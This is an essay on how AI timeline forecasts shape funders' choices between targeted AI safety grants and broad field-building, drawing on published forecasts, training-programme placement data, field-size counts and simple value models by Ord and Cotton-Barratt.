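# How AI timelines divide funders between targeted safety projects and broad field-building

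## The two kinds of grant and the question of when AI arrives

Philanthropic funders pay for research and policy work meant to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. The largest philanthropic funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Some funders prefer narrow projects that produce results soon, while others prefer to expand the research workforce and its institutions, which usually takes longer. A common explanation is that they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by being able to take over if its goals conflict with human ones.

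Two hypothetical $5 million grants illustrate the choice between targeted projects and field-building. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189* listed a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for helping AI companies inspect each other. Suppose a funder with the same aim pays a team $5 million up front to spend eighteen months developing a procedure that lets one company check another's safety claims without seeing its trade secrets. The companies would have a tool for that one problem by the middle of 2028. Now suppose another funder spends $5 million on doctoral fellowships, enough to support ten students for five years at an assumed $100,000 per student per year. If they start in autumn 2027, their first useful papers might come out around 2030, and they would finish their training in 2032, though nobody can say today what they will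 be working on by then.

The inspection work is a targeted project, which is a grant for a defined piece of work on a named catastrophic risk, meant to deliver within a year or two. The fellowships are broad field-building, which means grants that enlarge the general research workforce and its institutions, including academic centres and open research programmes. In the example, the two differ most in their payoff lag, the time between paying out a grant and the first useful work that results from it. The lag is about eighteen months for the inspection procedure and about three years for the fellowships, whose main product comes even later.

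### Subject and speed

Some targeted grants produce results quickly and others slowly, and the same is true of broad grants. But people in this debate tend to use "targeted" to mean "fast" and "broad" to mean "slow". The definition of a targeted project above also includes speed, because funders usually have fast projects in mind.

| | Pays within about two years | Pays after several years |
|---|---|---|
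| **One named risk** | A procedure for AI companies to inspect each other | Methods for verifying a US–China treaty on superintelligence |
| **The field as a whole** | A three-month course that moves experienced engineers into safety work | Doctoral fellowships |

Treaty verification is a narrow subject, but work on it may still take a long time. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave a Cold War example in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, and someone eventually realized that they could saw the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes would see the pieces. Ord argued that people reach ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a while. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay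 published by Forethought in March 2026, he lists other work that is slow to produce results. The list includes founding a research field and training students in it, but also writing a book and rising through the ranks of a government, neither of which necessarily enlarges the field.

This matters because the date when a funder expects transformative AI directly affects the table's columns and only indirectly affects its rows. A funder who comes to expect it in 2028 has a reason to drop both the treaty work and the fellowships, but that date alone is no reason to drop the three-month course.

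Two funders may disagree about when AI will arrive but be divided over grants for some other reason. A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change their conclusion on the matter in dispute. Suppose one funder turns down the fellowships because she expects AI by 2029, and another turns them down because he thinks universities reward publication over useful safety work. Their grants look the same, but if both became convinced that AI will arrive in 2045, she might well start paying for fellowships and he would not, because the date is a crux only for her.

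### Timelines as distributions

A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. When people quote a single year, it is usually the median, meaning they see a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by then. Timelines are short when most of the probability falls within about five years and long when most of it falls more than ten years away, though many people's timelines fit neither description.

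These distributions nearly always rise steeply in the near future and have a long tail to the right. One reason is simply that a future event cannot happen before today, which cuts off the left side but not the right. Another is that forecasters are mostly unsure about the speed of progress, and errors in speed have unequal effects on dates. If the remaining distance would take six years at the current speed, doubling the speed brings arrival forward by three years, while halving it delays arrival by six. According to a reply on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, computing power and human research labour also grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, so the same uncertainty spreads over more calendar years.

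Forecasters may also doubt their own picture of the world. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His main reason for giving some probability to dates after 2045 was a residual worry that he might be fundamentally wrong about everything.

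With a distribution of this shape, it matters a lot which summary number a funder picks. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and is probably the best-known advocate of short timelines. In early 2026, his distribution peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with an 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) from 2027 to some point after 2050.

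The peak, or mode, is the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would arrive by then, which matters to a funder planning for that year. The median is a better guide to the odds, but it doesn't show the spread. Ord suspects that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five". The interval does show the spread. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

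Ord also split the same distribution by the US presidential term in which AI arrives: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A grant that pays off in January 2033, at the end of the second of those terms, has a 37% chance of paying off in time under this distribution, even though the forecaster is known for short timelines. A funder who considered only the median date would judge the same grant worthless, because it would pay off two or three years too late. Ord concludes that people should plan for the full range of dates.

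Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the *AI 2027* scenario was its writers' modal forecast and that their median forecasts were later. Many news outlets nonetheless reported 2027 as a firm prediction.

### What forecasters expect now

Kokotajlo's distribution is already out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 he had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, published a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their dates are now the earliest of the prominent forecasts.

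The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and experienced forecasters in April and May, and the panel's forecasts are at the late end. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares the panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with those of other forecasters. Ord and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are in between. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the Metaculus question from March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats the question's criteria.

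| Forecaster | What counts as arrival | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
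| Metaculus users, March 2026 | One software system that meets a list of criteria, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Median September 2032 | Longterm Wiki, Manifold |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from about 3 to more than 100 years away | *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* |
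| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | Lee |

The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the Institute's June 2026 write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Without that assumption, the date would be later. Ord's timelines count as long by the definitions above because his median is twelve years away, though he gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and describes his view as "broad".

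Dates as far apart as 2027 and 2050 partly reflect different definitions of AI's arrival. A single company could replace its research staff with AI years before AI does 90% of the world's desk work at a tolerable price. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post of November 2026, Mowshowitz separates several events that people date under the heading "timelines": the building of a system with some capability, its effects in the physical world, visible takeover by AI, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For a funder who wants to prevent a takeover, the deadline is the Point of No Return. Ord chooses his threshold on similar grounds, since he wants plans to produce results before it. A funder worried about mass unemployment may have much longer. Alexander gives only even odds that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of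 becoming able to do 90% of them. A date without a definition is close to useless for planning, a complaint Lee makes about the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Ord reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who all answered the same question about the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, although their distributions overlapped a good deal.

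The evidence behind the newest and earliest dates is also disputed. A report of 5 November by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. After four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts, and OpenAI, which released richer data on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Mowshowitz agrees with the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at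 somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing far shorter tasks than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

The late dates are also open to doubt because of the recent record of the people who give them. Todd found that over the past eighteen months, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. His own forecast, more bullish than most, was that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. These errors were about benchmarks and company revenue, and they don't necessarily mean that the AGI forecasts are wrong too. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment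 by now, and so far they have been right.

A funder therefore has reason to discount the forecasts at both ends of the table and to expect the forecasts to keep changing. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, while a doctoral fellowship commits money for five years.

### How "long" came to mean what "short" once meant

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, observes that forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics now fall within a window of about three to twenty years. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with short timelines believed that very advanced AI might arrive in as little as ten or twenty years, while those with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. Toner cites a 2016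 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Some forecasts are still later than her window, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050, but "long" now usually means ten to twenty years.

Older arguments about funding can mislead readers who don't realize that "short timelines" once meant a longer period than it does now. In the debate Toner describes, people with short timelines wanted investment in safety research and an international consensus on which systems were too dangerous to build. They wanted this work to start at once because it could take decades. Someone who argued in 2016 that funders should build up the field because timelines were short had in mind a period that a funder in 2026 would call long, and the 2026 funder would cite that long timeline as a reason for the same grants. Both arguments are consistent with the same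 principle, that the shorter the timeline, the more a grant's delay in producing results counts against it.

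## How long it takes to grow a research field

Delay counts more heavily against some kinds of field-building than others, because some take much longer to produce results. A course or a mentored programme can have someone doing useful safety work within about a year. A doctoral fellowship takes several years, and a university centre may still be small after nine. But the quick programmes often recruit people whom universities have already spent years training. Their organisers also know far more about where graduates work than about whether the training got them those jobs.

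### Duration, cost and placement

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, teaches an introductory online course on AI safety. ARENA runs a bootcamp in the machine-learning skills that safety research needs. MATS pairs junior researchers with established ones, who supervise them through a twelve-week research project. University posts, doctoral fellowships and new centres are slower ways to grow the field.

Most of the placement figures come from the programmes themselves, in BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* and the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* by utilistrutil (2024). The costs of ARENA and MATS come from Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* and *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*, and are rough because the wiki is machine-written. The sizes of university groups come from a count of the whole field in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by McAleese (2025).

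| Instrument | Duration | Cost | Share later in the field | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course (BlueDot, 2022) | About 12 weeks, part-time | £440 per student | 37% after two years | BlueDot Impact |
| Bootcamp (ARENA) | A few weeks | About $5,000 per career change | No separate figure | Longterm Wiki |
| Mentored programme (MATS, first four cohorts) | 12 weeks | About $27,000 per person | 78% of those who answered a survey | utilistrutil; cost from Longterm Wiki |
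| New professor's research group | Three or four years to reach 4–12 people | No figure | No figure | McAleese (size only) |
| Doctoral fellowship | About five years | $500,000 per student, as assumed in the opening example | No figure | – |
| University centre | Seven to nine years to reach 10–20 people | No figure | No figure | McAleese (size only) |

BlueDot Impact's course takes little time. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the early-2023 round as eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, at around four hours a week. For the 2022 round, BlueDot accepted 342 participants from 450 applications, according to *2022 AI alignment course*, a summary of the follow-up. By 2024, 123 of those participants were working roughly full time on AI safety, including 18 who had already been doing so when the course began. Longterm Wiki gives 37% as a rate of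 "career conversion" for training programmes, which is too generous if it comes from BlueDot, because it would include people who already worked in the field. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half the participants in that round completed a project and 67% attended the eighth session.

The 78% figure for MATS is uncertain because only 46% of alumni answered. That was 72 people, which implies about 157 alumni in total, and about 56 of the 72 said they worked on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

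"Working on AI safety" can also mean independent research or study for a PhD. MATS found that 61% of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. But a third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and only 6% were at technical safety organisations, which means that many of the 61% must have been people no safety organisation had hired. The PhD students had gone from one of the fastest programmes into one of the slowest. Another 17% of the group had found no job by December 2024.

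Publications are a better guide than job titles to how long new researchers take to become productive. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, only about 36% of respondents from the newest cohort, the eighth, had published anything since the programme, compared with about 73% from the seventh and 74% from the sixth. MATS runs roughly two cohorts a year, so most alumni who will publish seem to do so within about a year. Each cohort had only about thirty respondents, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Still, the results fit a comment in the discussion below Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, where one participant says that in many cases people go from getting engaged to doing useful work in under a year, even some university students. Asya Bergal funds such programmes at Coefficient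 Giving.

There is much less data on the slower ways to grow a field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls support for PhDs and career changes one of the most effective ways to enlarge the pool of technical researchers, but it gives no numbers on cost or retention. McAleese's list at least shows how fast university groups grow. David Bau's interpretability group, founded in 2022, had 12 people by 2025. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and He He's at New York University, both founded in 2021, had 10 and four respectively.

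The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley was founded in 2016 and had 10 people nine years later, according to McAleese, though a member of CHAI replied that 18 was closer. METR had 31 people and the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff two years after each was founded. Headcount understates what a university centre contributes, because its students leave to work elsewhere. But a funder who needs a working team by 2028 would do better to start a nonprofit.

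Growing a policy field may take longer still. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, thinks it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years writing reports until a consensus forms and only then advocate for it, but he expects that would be too late.

### From a book in 2015 to an organisation in 2023

MATS began in 2021 as a part-time project by Stanford students. Its best-known result is probably Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal how he came to start it. In his first week of university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, then started a PhD, all to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he began research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.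 He paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was building tests for deceptive models, and founded Apollo, which had 19 people by 2025.

The lag was under a year measured from MATS and about eight years measured from the book. A funder can count on the short lag only while there are people like Hobbhahn, who have already done most of a long technical education and are looking for a way into the field. The supply of such people in 2023 depended on what universities had been teaching since about 2015. A twelve-week programme can use up that supply quickly but do little to replenish it.

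Credit is even harder to establish than timing. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the programme, and Hobbhahn agrees. But he also calls the personal grant super important and mentions the people who encouraged him and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. If all of these were necessary, each funder could truthfully claim full credit for Apollo, and anyone adding up their impact reports would count it several times.

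### How much the programmes caused

BlueDot estimates that 20 of the 105 people who moved into AI safety after its 2022 course would not be there without it, and says it helped the other 85 get into useful work sooner. The course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £1,200 for each graduate now in the field but £7,500 for each career the course caused. The figure of 20 is a guess, because BlueDot compared the plans people reported in 2022 with what they told it in 2024, and plans can change for reasons other than the course.

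Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people sign up because they are already interested, so the organisers will "never know the counterfactual". The essay *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, which quotes him, points out that a placement rate does not distinguish between moving someone into the right job sooner and recruiting someone who would never have found the field. How much each is worth to a funder depends on the funder's timelines. Getting a researcher started a year early is worth a lot if AI arrives in three years but not much if it arrives in thirty, whereas a recruit who would otherwise have gone into finance is worth more the longer she has to work.

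Speeding people up may be the more common effect, though the evidence for it is thin too. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one in ten respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving also asked 329 people in or near the field what had influenced their careers. Without being prompted, 60% named a programme that its capacity-building team funded among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through the programmes themselves and that everyone knew who was asking. She also warns that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Because the survey reached people who had stayed, it can't show how many others went through the same university groups and then took jobs elsewhere.

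Job-training programmes outside AI have had much stricter tests. Fein and Dastrup (2022), in *Benefits that Last*, evaluated Year Up, an American programme for young adults, by randomly assigning 2,544 eligible people to a group that staff encouraged to enrol or a group that they kept out. In a similar trial of another programme, WorkAdvance, participants earned more than the control group after seven years but were not detectably more likely to have a job, according to *Employment and earnings effects WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, CLEAR's review for the US labour department. Without a control group, researchers counting graduates with jobs would have credited WorkAdvance with work that people would have found anyway.

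MATS could run a trial like this. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so it could draw lots among the applicants near the cut-off and follow both those admitted and those turned away. With a few dozen people in each group, the trial could detect only a large effect, but it would still give better evidence than any placement rate.

### The size of the field

McAleese estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He calculated that technical staff grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, and non-technical staff by about 30%. At 21%, the technical workforce doubles about every three and a half years.

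His two totals imply faster growth, about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, though part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The 30% figure is also odd because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical numbers, and linear growth means a smaller percentage increase each year.

McAleese found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. For the non-technical ones, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. His total therefore covers only people at organisations he recognised as doing AI safety. The CHAI researcher complained that it leaves out many Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The total can also be too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter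 of its work concerned transformative AI.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026, and a newer figure is hard to reconcile with it. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety. That would be almost everyone on McAleese's list. Either the field is much bigger than he found or BlueDot uses a looser definition, and probably both.

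### Who can supervise the newcomers

80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, expect about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows to train in AI safety in 2026. If McAleese's growth rates still hold, the organisations he counted will add about 280 jobs in a year, or one for every eight fellows. This ratio is crude, since some people do several fellowships, some fill jobs left by departing staff, and the count misses many employers. But even if there were three times as many openings, most fellows would not get one.

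The field is not short of beginners. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and they described a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before supervision suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Some interviewees said that a three-month project is too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close guidance.

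The mentor shortage seems to have eased at MATS. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 scholars. By 2026 it had around 100 mentors for 120 fellows. It also employs research managers to reduce mentors' workload, and its advertisement for a *Senior Research Manager* describes teams that each support roughly 20 to 64 scholars. But mentoring a fellow for twelve weeks is much easier than employing and managing one for years, so the bottleneck may have moved from the programmes to the employers.

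Managers and organisers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. As early as 2024, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which drew on 31 interviews, found that organisations growing from 10 to 30 staff wanted managers and communicators as well as researchers.

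This weakens the case for funding another introductory course. A grant that trains research managers, or brings in experienced people from other fields, could enlarge the workforce faster than one that produces more applicants. Training programmes also take longer to add researchers to the field than their own figures show, because a fellow who spends a year looking for a job starts work a year later.

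### When AI does the junior work

AI systems now do much of the coding and experimental work that junior researchers used to do. This could make each trainee more productive or make trainees unnecessary.

MATS Research's interviewees leaned towards the gloomier view. They said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones because they can see when generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with good judgement about what to investigate. Most of the technical organisations expected to value people who invent new research directions more highly within two years. In the 2024 interviews, by contrast, the big AI companies mainly wanted experienced researchers to work through their backlog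 of experiments.

These are employers' expectations, and nobody has measured how much safety research a junior researcher produces with and without AI. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked them, though they seemed "directionally correct".

One commenter on Bergal's essay went further. He expected AI to outdo top human experts at nearly everything by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI in research ability. If he worked in field-building, he said, he would already be putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another commenter disagreed. He argued that capable newcomers use the same AI models to get better, and that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research, while most comes from helping others understand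 the situation and what might be done about it. The first commenter granted that his argument applies much less to policy and communications, but maintained that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, since mentors gain nothing from working with them.

I think the scarcity of mentors matters most here. A senior researcher can spend a spare hour supervising a junior researcher or directing several AI agents, and the agents get more useful every few months. Supervising the junior is still the better use of that hour if she becomes a senior researcher soon enough to matter. But researchers have usually developed their judgement by running many experiments, and AI is taking over that work, so funders may have to pay for training that employers no longer have a reason to provide.

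Automation also affects slow programmes differently from fast ones. Someone who finishes a fellowship in 2026 can still be hired to run experiments. The doctoral students in the opening example would graduate in 2032, after employers expect demand for that work to fall, even if transformative AI is still years away. Their doctoral fellowships would make sense mainly as preparation for choosing research questions, and funders would have to select students and supervisors accordingly.

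## How the arrival date changes the value of a grant

The doctoral fellowships in the opening example would do nothing for safety if transformative AI arrived in 2029, but they might lead to fifteen years of useful work if it arrived in 2045. A funder who doesn't know the date has to average over the possibilities, and for each possible arrival date t she needs three numbers:

- p(t), the probability that AI arrives at t
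- B(t), the amount of useful work the grant will have produced by then
- w(t), the worth of one more unit of safety work in a world where AI arrives at t

She multiplies the three together for each date and adds up the results to get the value of the grant:

V = Σ p(t) × B(t) × w(t)

Her timelines affect only p(t). The payoff lag affects B(t), which stays at zero until the lag is over. The main reason w(t) changes with the date is crowding, which means that each extra unit of work adds less value as more people and money enter the field. By 2045 thousands more people may have worked on safety, so one extra paper would probably add less than it would if AI arrived in 2028. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives at a given date, which here is B(t) × w(t).

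### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A targeted grant and a field-building grant cost the same. The targeted grant produces 5 units of work, in time for any of the four arrival dates below. The field-building grant produces nothing for three years and then 2 units a year. Funder S has fairly short timelines and sees a 60% chance that AI arrives within six years. Funder L has long timelines and sees an 80% chance that AI takes twelve years or more.

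| AI arrives in | Targeted grant | Field-building, 3-year lag | Field-building, 1-year lag | S's probability | L's probability | Worth of a unit with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 0 | 2 | 30% | 5% | 0.694 |
| 6 years | 5 | 6 | 10 | 30% | 15% | 0.335 |
| 12 years | 5 | 18 | 22 | 25% | 40% | 0.112 |
| 25 years | 5 | 44 | 48 | 15% | 40% | 0.0105 |

Suppose first that there is no crowding, so w is 1 at every date. The field-building grant is then worth 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.25 × 18 + 0.15 × 44 = 12.9 to S. The targeted grant is worth 5, so S prefers field-building even though she thinks it has a 30% chance of producing nothing in time. More than half of the 12.9 comes from the possibility that AI takes 25 years, which she considers unlikely. L also prefers field-building, which is worth 25.7 to L, compared with 5 for the targeted grant.

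In the last column, crowding divides the worth of a unit by 1.2 for every year that AI takes to arrive. The possibility of a 25-year wait now adds almost nothing to the value of either grant. S prefers the targeted grant while L still prefers field-building, as the common explanation predicts.

| Assumptions | S: targeted | S: field-building | L: targeted | L: field-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
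| No crowding, 3-year lag | 5 | **12.9** | 5 | **25.7** |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year, 3-year lag | **1.69** | 1.18 | 0.67 | **1.29** |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year, 1-year lag | 1.69 | **2.11** | 0.67 | **1.76** |
| Crowding of 1.2 a year that stops after ten years, 3-year lag | 1.87 | **2.40** | 1.07 | **4.31** |

But S changes her mind if the lag falls from three years to one, as it might if the grant funded a short course for experienced engineers instead of funding doctorates. She breaks even at a lag of a little over a year and a half. She also changes her mind if crowding stops after ten years, perhaps because the field has recruited everyone it easily can. Her beliefs about AI are the same in all four rows.

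The rate of crowding matters just as much. With a three-year lag, both funders choose field-building if the worth of a unit falls by a factor of less than about 1.13 a year, and both choose the targeted grant if the factor is more than about 1.38. Their timelines lead them to different grants only if the factor is between those values. Two funders who disagree only about the arrival date may therefore fund the same things, while a disagreement about crowding can lead funders to different grants even when they expect the same date.

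### Ord's case for building first

The oldest careful argument about timing favours field-building. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when different kinds of work against threats to humanity's survival do the most good. He found one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI was the critical one, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later, when she understood the problem better.

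Ord gave four reasons to do certain kinds of work early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better management bring benefits in all the years that follow. Growth compounds, and he thought an hour of early movement-building could well yield a hundred hours of labour later. Some work is also serial, so its steps must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was least sure of this fourth reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

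Nearsightedness lowers B(t) for early targeted research, because some of that research is useless by the time AI arrives. Growth raises B(t) for field-building at late dates. Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might have ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, field-building was a hundred times better. He did not derive either figure, but even a much smaller gap would have been enough for most funders to choose field-building.

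Ord's conclusion depended on how much time was left. He cited a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly on setting direction and building capacity, then doing more direct research in the decades after.

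The first decade of Ord's 2014 schedule ended in 2024, and his median arrival date is now 2038, so by that schedule the emphasis should already be moving towards direct research. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection than it was, because researchers can now study the systems AI companies are building. A funder who cites the essay today as a reason to build the field first has to show that enough time remains for growth to compound.

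### Cotton-Barratt's case for early scenarios

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt accepted much of Ord's reasoning but argued that uncertainty about the date favours more direct work now. If AI comes late, many people will have had the chance to work on its safety. If it comes early, only those already in a position to help can do so, and each does a larger share of the total work.

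His model assumes that when nobody knows how much work a problem will take, each tenfold range of possible amounts is equally likely to contain the answer. Suppose that making AI safe takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step takes a thousand times as much work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work x, so one more unit of work adds a chance proportional to 1/x. This quantifies the effect of crowding. If ten times as much work will have gone into the problem by the time AI arrives, an extra unit is worth a tenth as much.

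Cotton-Barratt then compared work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate four ratios. Eight people estimated the first after a discussion, and he collected five estimates of each of the others.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, divided by that of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
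| Relevance of today's work to AI soon, divided by its relevance to AI later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| All the work AI later will have received in the end, divided by the same for AI soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far on AI later, divided by work done so far on AI soon | 3 | 1–10 |

In his first model, today's work doesn't affect how much work other people do. The value of work on AI soon relative to work on AI later is the product of the first three ratios, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. AI soon was less than a quarter as likely as AI later, but work on it was about three times as valuable because other people would do so little of it.

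In his second model, work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, and the total keeps growing exponentially, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so crowding no longer reduces the value of the contribution. The answer then depends only on the first and last ratios, whose product (0.22 × 3 = 0.66) slightly favours the scenario in which AI arrives later.

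The two models correspond roughly to the two kinds of grant. The targeted grant in the worked example produces a fixed amount of work, as in the first model. The field-building grant falls between the models, because it adds 2 units a year however large the field becomes. If its recruits recruited others at the same rate as the whole field grows, B(t) would rise as fast as w(t) fell, and field-building would be worth as much if AI arrived late as if it arrived fairly early. Cotton-Barratt thought such growth probably can't continue until AI arrives, because it would have to level off at some point. The growth must also eventually produce something other than more growth, and *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) observes that building a movement can't always be better than direct work.

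He concluded that work on the two scenarios was of broadly similar value and, more tentatively, that the scenario in which AI comes soon was getting too little attention. He based this partly on the models and partly on psychology. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look as though they wasted twenty years, and few people want to risk that. When a reader asked under his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, how to prepare, he suggested studying the most plausible designs for AI, working on containment and collecting data on human values in case AI could learn them easily, though he added that all of it could turn out to be useless.

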